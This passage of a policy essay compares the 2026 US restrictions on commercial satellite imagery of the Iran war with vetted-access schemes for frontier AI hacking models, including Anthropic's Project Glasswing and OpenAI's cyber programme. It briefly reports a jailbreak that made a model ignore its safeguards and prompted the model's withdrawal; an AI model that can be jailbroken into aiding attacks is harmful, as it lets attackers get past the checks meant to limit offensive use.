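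Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond. But she accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

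On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

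In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree, because the court had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other.

### How the AI dispute differs

In 2001 the government paid Space Imaging to refuse other customers, whereas in 2026 it wanted Anthropic to drop limits on what the government itself could do. Space Imaging was struggling and took the money, while Anthropic had enough other business to risk a $200 million contract. A smaller AI company that depended on the Pentagon might have accepted the new terms, and the public might never have heard about it.

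Like Ukraine, the Pentagon worried about relying on a service that someone else could change or withdraw. The appeals court considered this a legitimate reason to stop using the service. The same worry could justify choosing another supplier, but it is a weaker reason for telling contractors which models they may use, unless those models become part of the Pentagon's own systems.

The formal label also gave Anthropic something to challenge in court. The company would have had a much weaker case if the Pentagon had quietly let the contract expire, especially since even Lin accepted that the military was free to choose its suppliers. A rule on government pressure that covers only formal orders would therefore miss deals like the one for Ikonos. Governments could at least publish any contract that stops an AI company or an image supplier from serving other customers.

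Organisations that use a hosted AI model should check who holds the contract. A hospital that gets a model through a government programme could lose access if the government and the developer have a dispute, as Ukrainian soldiers lost access to satellite images because of a dispute between their president and Trump. A direct contract with a notice period would give the hospital time to switch. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would remove this risk, though the model might be weaker.

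## The withholding of Middle East images in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the US government limited what the public could see of the war with Iran by asking American satellite companies to withhold their images. It did not issue a shutter control order, and it did not buy exclusive rights as it had in 2001. Planet Labs agreed to withhold new images of Iran and much of the surrounding region indefinitely. Vantor, its main American competitor, also set limits but said the government had not asked it to.

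### From a four-day delay to an indefinite one

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf. At first, satellite images reached the public quickly. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Pentagon had not yet released details of the strike. The *New York Times* published a first survey of damage to American bases a day later.

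Planet usually released its sharp images a few hours after taking them, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). On 6 March the company announced a four-day delay, and it then tightened the limit twice.

| Date | Planet's limit on new images | Area | Whose decision, according to Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | four-day delay | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | Planet's |
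| 9 March | 14-day delay | the same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Planet's, after consulting experts inside and outside government |
| 4 April | indefinite withholding of images taken since 9 March | all of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region | Planet's, at the US government's request |
| early July | access at least partly restored | not reported | no public explanation |

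Planet told customers about the 14-day delay on Monday 9 March, according to *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), a Reuters report published by Arab News, though some accounts date the delay to 10 or 11 March. At the time, Planet denied that any government had required the change. A spokesperson said "It is Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

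On 4 April Planet told customers by email that the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the area. Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The trade publication SatNews (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was enforcing a blackout, but Planet described compliance as voluntary in its email.

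The new policy also applied to older images. With a 14-day delay, customers on 4 April could have seen images taken up to 21 March. Withholding everything taken since 9 March therefore included 13 days of images that were already 14 to 26 days old. If Planet had kept to its schedule, it had already released these images, and some customers probably had copies.

Planet's satellites kept taking pictures throughout, but software hid them from ordinary customers. When Planet restored access in early July, it also opened the archive, SatNews reports. Researchers could then see collapsed buildings at Iranian drone factories and new fortifications at underground military sites.

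### Did the restrictions return in November?

Most of the news reports about the restrictions in late November and early December summarise a *New York Times* opinion piece of 11 November by Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who works with public sources, and the journalist Zach Toombs. The reports described the restrictions as current, which made it look as though Planet had imposed them again. But one of the fuller summaries, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), mentions no new government request and reports that Planet had "partially restored" access by the time the opinion piece appeared.

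The restrictions probably never ended completely. On 9 July, days after SatNews reported the restoration, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) reported that American companies were still limiting access to sharp images of Iran and its neighbours. The article, in Russian, is a second-hand account of a *New York Times* investigation. It also lists blank areas far from the fighting, including Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan.

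In *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, posted on 6 October, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers that for six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images of some places in the Middle East, Europe and North America. These zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks as tensions eased. News outlets used Planet's picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so Planet was releasing at least some images of the Middle East by early October.

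Some limits were still in force in early December, but they were looser than in April. Ballinger and Toombs reported that the restrictions had covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as the areas around American bases. The exact boundaries are hard for outsiders to establish. Ballinger drew his own map of the restricted areas, and Apollo Mapping asks customers to email the place they want so it can check.

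### How managed access worked

Planet called its April arrangement a "managed access model". It withheld new images of the area by default and released some case by case. The Wire's *Trump Asks Satellite Imaging Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Visuals* quotes the two grounds for release as "urgent, mission-critical requirements" and "the public interest". Planet also had to judge that an image posed no risk to safety.

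These tests conflict in the cases that matter most. A fresh picture of a damaged American base is of obvious public interest, but it could also show Iran whether its missiles had hit. Planet's criteria do not settle which consideration should take priority, so someone had to decide each time.

Authorised government clients still received images immediately during the four-day delay, according to OnGeo Intelligence's *Planet Labs Restrict Satellite Imagery Access of Iranian Misuse in Ongoing Conflict*. IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms* cites another report that American military customers faced no delay. The indefinite policy was meant to protect American and allied forces, so it probably kept this exception.

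Planet does not appear to have disclosed which government office made the request, how long an applicant could expect to wait, or how many applications it refused. It is also unclear who made the final decision. SatNews reported that the Pentagon reviewed images before release, but the passages of Planet's email that news outlets quoted contain nothing about such a review.

In April, an aid organisation seeking a picture of a bombed village from Planet had no published deadline for a decision and no known way to appeal. Even Germany's screening system, which is partly secret, gives sellers a deadline and a right to object.

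### Vantor's separate rules

Vantor's policy was older and more selective. During a conflict, Vantor may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating, or of areas that adversaries are attacking. It has restricted images of American bases for years, according to CBS News. The company told Reuters in April that the US government had not contacted it.

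This seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Both companies could be right if officials thought Vantor's existing rules were already strict enough. Officials may also have made their wishes known informally. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access, without giving direct orders.

Vantor's treatment of journalists changed during the first weeks of the war. In March it said it would not delay the images of Iran and the Middle East that it gave free to news organisations, though it had never given them pictures of American or allied forces. By early April it had told Breaking Defense that it had slowed the distribution of images of the Persian Gulf. A spokesman later told the Columbia Journalism Review that Vantor's policies had "remained consistent for many years". That may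 be true of the written policy, which let the company tighten access whenever it chose.

Planet had restricted images before. After war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, it imposed a 30-day delay on images of the territory but continued to cover it extensively. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the main difference in 2026 was that the public knew about the restrictions. But the 2026 restrictions also covered a larger area and a longer period than any earlier case that the magazine could find.

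### A request instead of an order

The government has never formally invoked shutter control, the licensing power it has held since the 1990s. Under the 2020 rules, a restriction should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Planet's policy would have been hard to defend under that standard. Even in March, the zone without new images ran from Egypt to the Gulf states and included Turkey and Djibouti. From April, the restriction was to last until the war ended.

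The government avoided that test by making its request voluntary. The request may also have covered satellites that an order could not, because the government has given up the right to impose shutter control on satellites in Tier 1. It is unclear which tiers applied to Planet's and Vantor's satellites in 2026.

Companies had good commercial reasons to agree. Some satellite operators get as much as 59 per cent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, Рудич reports. Defence and intelligence was also Planet's fastest-growing business, expanding by more than half in 2025. Such a company can legally refuse a request from its largest customer, but it may worry about losing the next contract. It also has little reason to go to court over a request it can simply accept.

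The US government could make a similar request of a company that sells it access to a hosted AI model. The company could switch off an ability for most customers within hours and leave it on for the government. Users might notice the change without learning who had asked for it. Planet told its customers that it had received the request, though the law on voluntary requests doesn't seem to have required it to.

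### What a delay can protect

The security argument is strongest for images taken just after an attack. An army that has fired a missile at a base can use them to check whether it destroyed the target and decide whether to fire again. Recent images can also reveal temporary camps and supply routes. Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* reports that the American military claimed to have destroyed Iran's military space command within the first week. If Iran had lost some of its ability to watch American forces, commercial images would have become more useful to it.

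Most of this information goes out of date fast. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the Columbia Journalism Review, "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem." He doubted that an indefinite delay added anything. Aircraft and troops have often moved within two weeks, and a commander deciding whether to strike again cannot wait that long.

But a two-week delay does not protect every target. If the Americans had replaced a destroyed radar or put up new barracks in late March, a picture released in mid-April would have shown Iran where to aim, which images from before the war would not have done. A 30-day delay, like the one Planet used in Gaza, would have protected more of these targets for a while and still have given researchers a complete record. Indefinite withholding protects them for longer, but it also hides everything else in the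 area.

The choice of area is harder to justify. Iran can inspect its own bombed factories and schools from the ground, so it would usually learn little from pictures of them. Withholding images of all of Iran mainly kept foreigners from seeing the results of American and Israeli strikes. Images of some places may have helped Iran, such as those where American forces were operating secretly or where an image could show that Iran's camouflage had failed. A restriction on those places alone would have been much smaller.

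Iran also had other sources of satellite images. It published pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes on facilities used by the United States and its partners, so it could already assess the damage without Planet, at least at those sites. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered them.

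An imperfect restriction can still do some good. Planet's daily images might have been more useful to Iran than occasional ones from other sources. No public evidence shows that Iran used images from any American supplier, and the public cannot know whether it would have started. A plausible danger is enough to justify a short delay, which does little harm to researchers, but an indefinite delay requires better evidence, and the government has not published any.

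General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, had less confidence in restrictions. He told a conference on 1 April that growing transparency was "just the way it is" and that the military had to adapt. He wanted military war games to include an enemy who uses commercial images. Hiding or moving equipment would protect it from Chinese and Iranian satellites as well as American ones.

### How reporters filled the gap

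Reporters who had relied on Planet turned to suppliers outside the United States. Some bought images through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Others paid Airbus, which charged a few hundred dollars per image. Airbus would not tell Breaking Defense whether it had set delays or other limits, but American news organisations could still get its pictures of damage in Iran.

The Sentinel satellites, part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, provided free images. These were much less sharp than the withheld ones, so they worked best for large objects and wide areas. The *New York Times* used them to show how much Israel had destroyed in towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg and others identified tankers that were probably loading near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. In May Reuters used three kinds of Sentinel satellite to find a suspected oil spill there that covered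 dozens of square kilometres.

The investigative group Bellingcat used a tool to look for damage in Sentinel-1 radar images. For *New Lines Magazine*, the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues studied Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They combined weather and environmental satellite data with social media videos to work out where the smoke was going. When these sources were not sharp enough, the magazine bought an image from Airbus.

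The *Washington Post* used this approach to count damage at American bases. Reporters located 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2, according to Kelevitch. The Iranian images did not show all the damage. In a separate search of older Planet images, reporters found ten more damaged or destroyed structures.

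Besides the 217 structures, the *Post* found 11 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment at the same 15 American sites, which is why some reports give the total as 228.

The count is probably too low. Iran chose which images to publish and had no reason to publicize its misses, but it may not have had a picture of every hit. Sentinel-2's resolution also limits what it can confirm. A building 20 m by 30 m covers only six pixels, which may be enough to show that the building is gone, but a damaged radar dish 5 m across covers a quarter of one pixel. For small targets, reporters therefore had to rely more on the Iranian pictures.

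Within days of the first restrictions, AFP and independent researchers found AI-generated satellite images on social media. Iranian state-aligned media published one that they said showed a destroyed American radar, but its maker had altered an unrelated picture from Google Earth. A current image from Planet would have easily disproved such a claim, so the government and Planet made Iranian propaganda harder to refute by withholding it.

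Some work had no good substitute for the withheld images. In 2023, Ballinger had helped build a tool that used free European images alongside sharper American ones to find destruction in Gaza. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that without the sharper images it was harder to tell what kind of building had stood at a site or what weapon had hit it. The restrictions could also hinder work on refugee camps and Iran's nuclear programme. Reporters told the Columbia Journalism Review that they had dropped stories about weapons and damage to American equipment because they could not get Planet's images.

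### Security or embarrassment?

The public learned the government's reason for the April request mainly from Planet. The company told customers that officials had cited "safety and operational security reasons", according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The Pentagon declined to discuss the request with Reuters or TheWrap, and the Commerce Department, NOAA and the two main agencies that buy commercial images would not comment to the Columbia Journalism Review.

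Lair suspected the request had more to do with embarrassment over what satellite images had already revealed, such as the strike on the school in Minab. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, also thought the government wanted to limit the public's view of the war. Greer co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit that hopes to launch its own satellite, so he has an interest in showing that existing suppliers are unreliable.

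The timing fits both explanations. Planet's first delay came four days after CNN's report from Kuwait, but also in the first week of a war in which Iran was firing at American bases. In May, SatNews claimed that investigations had confirmed a direct link between the blackout and efforts to hide damage. Its main evidence was the *Post*'s count, which was published a month after the government's request. The count shows that officials had understated the damage, which gives them a possible motive, but it cannot show why they made the request.

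On 24 March, the journalist Ken Klippenstein published a leaked Space Force document that adds some evidence that officials cared about how the public interpreted satellite images. It advised satellite companies not to describe a target as "destroyed" and to write instead that an image showed a largely collapsed building covered in debris. That advice is reasonable on its own, because a picture cannot show whether a strike achieved its military purpose. But reporters were losing access to the images at the same time, so they had less chance to draw their own conclusions.

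The strongest reason for suspicion is the size of the restriction. Concern about targeting explains why officials would withhold fresh pictures of American bases, but it explains much less well why they would withhold month-old pictures of Iranian towns. Officials may simply have chosen one large area because it was easier for them to describe and for Planet to enforce than hundreds of small ones. Without the text of the request, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

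### Proposals for formal rules

A doctoral researcher argues in Articles of War that the countries that license satellites should set the conditions themselves, through licences, emergency powers or formal directions, rather than leave such decisions to companies. The Outer Space Treaty already requires these countries to supervise their companies' activities, and wartime restrictions can affect both the fighting and the civilians who depend on the images.

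A formal rule could require the government to name the area, give a reason and set an end date. It would also give a company or a news organisation something to challenge in court. But a power with a clear procedure may be easier to use than one that officials have avoided for 30 years. The rule would also have to address the Tier 1 exemption. If the government removed that exemption, American companies would again face limits that their foreign competitors did not.

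Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, draws a distinction that could help keep such a rule narrow. Evidence is about what has already happened, while military intelligence helps a commander decide what to do next. For example, a delayed picture of a destroyed hospital is mainly evidence, but a fresh analysis sent to one side in the war, marking the position of an air-defence system, is intelligence. A rule based on this distinction would restrict new images of military positions and automatically release older ones, much as Planet's 14-day delay did.

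Congress may take a different approach. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies. Militarnyi and Abdel-Ghani report that the plan concerns companies that work for the government, while NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) describes a plan for the whole industry that focuses mainly on those companies. The request may be connected to the intelligence bill the committee approved in July, which also deals with sensitive commercial images. No plan had been made public by early December.

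If the plan works through government contracts, it could cover the largest American suppliers regardless of their satellites' tier. The Pentagon could require a company to agree, as a condition of its next contract, to withhold images during a war. That would be clearer than an informal request, because the company would know the terms before it signed. But journalists and aid groups would not be parties to the contract. Unless Congress required the Pentagon to publish the terms, they might still learn about a restriction only when the images stopped arriving.

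## Restricted access to frontier AI models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their models' strongest hacking capabilities for vetted customers. Both companies publish more about who may apply than Planet did about who could get its withheld images. The US government has also limited access to frontier models, mostly under rules it has not published.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. In the preceding weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, almost entirely without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests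 had run five million times without detecting it.

Finding such a flaw lets a defender repair it or an attacker break in. Anthropic expected other models to gain similar skills soon, so it first gave Mythos to organisations that build or run important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

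Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the purpose of restricting access was to give defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached everyone. NOAA gave almost the same reason for its temporary conditions on new satellites. But NOAA set a deadline for ending its restrictions, while Anthropic widened access when it judged that its safeguards were ready.

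| Date in 2026 | Who could use the Mythos models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| June | about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic announces Fable 5, a public version with risky abilities blocked |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdraws Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a government order |
| 21 August | business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
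| 6 October | Anthropic announces that security teams can apply under published rules |

Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms for the current pair, released in November. When someone asked Fable 5 for risky help with hacking or biology, the service passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This limit is more selective than DigitalGlobe's blurring of its sharpest images, because Fable is weaker only on subjects Anthropic considers dangerous.

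The blocks still prevent a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the public models block most cybersecurity tasks, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it.

The August change was a compromise between public and vetted access. Mythos can scan a customer's code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it to write an attack. Similarly, a satellite company could sell a count of damaged buildings without selling the image. The method is not completely safe. Most companies' code includes open-source parts that others also use, so a flaw found in one of those parts could help someone attack another company.

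Mythos has also become cheaper. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68 per cent less. An attacker with modest funds could afford that, so protection depends almost entirely on the vetting.

### How Anthropic vets its customers

The October rules created three tiers of access to replace Glasswing and an older scheme for less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions for each tier.

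| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team | authorised practice attacks, writing attack code | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | organisations | 25 | none |

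An individual applicant needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the applicant already does such work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company testing its own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

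Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an intruder could reach its patient records. Its security staff could apply for the Defense tier and expect an answer in two days. But staging a practice attack requires the Red Team tier, and a small hospital is unlikely to have a team that qualifies. It would probably hire a testing firm, which needs Red Team access and then a separate approval to work for customers. The second approval takes about a week, so a firm new to the programme would wait at least three weeks for both. Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are currently running late.

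The separate approval addresses the resale problem, which Germany's satellite law mostly doesn't address. The testing firm's staff can use Claude, but the hospital receives only a finished report and cannot prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers do so. Anthropic can enforce this because the model stays on servers where the company can cut off access.

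Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, so the initial identity check matters more for them. Approved organisations must also protect their accounts, since anyone who stole a login would get the same abilities as the real customer. Anthropic relies on organisations' own assurances for many of these measures, such as background checks on staff in the upper tiers.

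Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to anyone independent. Anthropic does better than Germany's export office on published criteria and speed, at least in the lower tiers, but a German seller that is refused gets written reasons and can challenge the decision in court.

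### OpenAI, Google and the choice of defenders

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also has more than one level. In its guide to the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI recommended that most security teams use the ordinary GPT-5.5 model with fewer restrictions. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was trained to refuse fewer security requests.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its skills and the defensive work it plans, and warns that approval is not automatic. According to IT Brief New Zealand, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can attest that their login system resists phishing. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported that OpenAI was also wary of access to an earlier model through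 other firms' platforms, where it knows less about who is using the model and why.

OpenAI widened the programme in June. It released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and let vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the new model scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so the special version's main attraction is probably that it refuses fewer requests. By November OpenAI also had a GPT-6 Cyber model.

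Google is a Glasswing partner and sells Claude through its cloud service, where approved customers must agree to share data with Anthropic. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (October 2026), Google also released its own Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first, but a limited first release isn't necessarily a programme for vetting people who do sensitive work.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the concern that AI companies now help decide which security firms succeed. Two of the largest firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the first Glasswing partners, and for months they had a tool that many smaller rivals could not buy. Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with them, because a repair in widely used software protects more people than one in a small firm's product. That case weakened with time, and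 the October rules let the smaller rivals apply. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but eight months later Anthropic still makes the decisions, with the government's help in the top tier.

### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

Anthropic publishes running totals for its own scanning of open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic gave these figures for 2 November:

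| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a much lower number of repairs. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck took its figures from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry per flaw, not from the totals in the table.

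The ledger seems to lag behind the totals. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity noticed a similar gap around the start of September, when the totals showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over the next two months, the totals rose by 208 to 629 and the ledger rose by 15 to 217. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping. Anthropic also hides many details in the ledger until a project has had time to make a repair, which may explain part of the difference. Until Anthropic reconciles the two, 629 is probably the better estimate of patches, and 217 is a minimum.

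Even the higher figure is only one in eight of the reported flaws, up from about one in 16 in May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports. At the autumn rate of roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even with no new reports.

They will not need to patch all of them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a free scanning service that Anthropic launched in October, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming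 Findings* (2026).

Claude also seems to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers called only 51.3 per cent critical or high. A volunteer who receives ten urgent reports may have to read them all to find that about half can wait.

The ledger leaves out most of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits the repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. In a survey, partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with about 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the survey covered only some partners. However, these figures count flaws found, and the surveyed partners had received free use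 of the model.

Some evidence suggests that partners fixed more. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck's figure does not show that the whole project produced 217 repairs, but outsiders have no comparable way to check what the partners did.

These numbers don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Of the 442 flaws with official identifiers whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. The other 440 may have been repaired in time, or attackers may have had no interest in them. A patch also doesn't protect a system until someone installs it.

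### Was the head start long enough?

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar skills could be expected in October or early November. By then, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

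Too few people are available to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed as many as 4,147 findings that had not yet gone to maintainers, though some were duplicates. Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 cases in which somebody fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and an attacker could have found those flaws too.

AI could speed up repairs, but a study by researchers at the software company 1Password suggests it cannot yet do them alone. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested whether two models with vetted-access settings could repair six serious and complicated flaws. A repair succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few attempts passed. Often the model blocked one route and left another open. The study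 used hard cases and models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, so current models may do better on ordinary flaws.

Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations by June, but giving them access was too narrow a use of the time gained by delaying the model's release. The maintainers responsible for most open-source repairs were often outside the programme, and many had no staff to spare. If a developer delays a model to help defenders, paying people to make repairs may do more good than another month of delay. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because in August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, though these pay for use of the model and not for maintainers' wages.

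Satellite companies could copy one idea from the ledger. Before Anthropic reveals a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. When it later releases them, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed. Planet could have published a hash of every image it withheld in 2026. The hashes would have revealed nothing to Iran, and reporters could later have used them to prove that a released image was the original.

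### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It provides for a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and a voluntary clearing house where companies can share software flaws. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any compulsory licence and cites no law that would authorise one. It predicts that without such a law, the courts would quickly block a licensing system.

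Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. The article criticised the decision as arbitrary because the government had carried out no formal tests and had set no threshold for what was too dangerous.

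Both models became available again on 1 July. Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. For 19 days, the order had kept the model from possible attackers, but also from defenders who were using it to find flaws. Cutting off those defenders may have been justified if the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, but the public has seen no evidence either way.

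The government restricted the next major model by request. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed leaks that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that federal officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI had seen a competitor lose two products two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to agree. Planet was in a similar position in April, except that it depended on the government mainly as a customer.

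Officials reportedly settled the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), both concluded that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was still withholding information.

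Officials can easily defend keeping their exact tests for hacking skills secret, because a developer could train its model to pass published tests. That doesn't explain why the public cannot know which kinds of model are covered or who makes the decision. In the 2000s, the Defense Department kept many of the reasons for satellite limits secret, but NOAA still published the procedure, the deadlines and the officials responsible.

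Tech Policy Press warns that using training compute alone to decide which models the framework covers would miss later changes, such as fine-tuning, that make a model more dangerous without much extra computing. It recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do.

The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers had little reason to join a voluntary American scheme anyway. NOAA's tiers would loosen a limit once a foreign competitor offered the same imagery, but there is no public sign that the AI framework has a similar rule. An American company could therefore delay a model for a month while customers downloaded a similarly capable Chinese one.

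A 30-day preview is still a mild measure. A developer loses perhaps a third of a three-month lead over open-weight rivals if it waits until the preview ends to start selling, and less if it shares the model while finishing its own tests. The preview would be most useful if officials spent the month warning the operators of vulnerable systems. If they use it to negotiate who may buy the model, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6, the preview becomes much harder to distinguish from a licence.

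### Access for outside researchers

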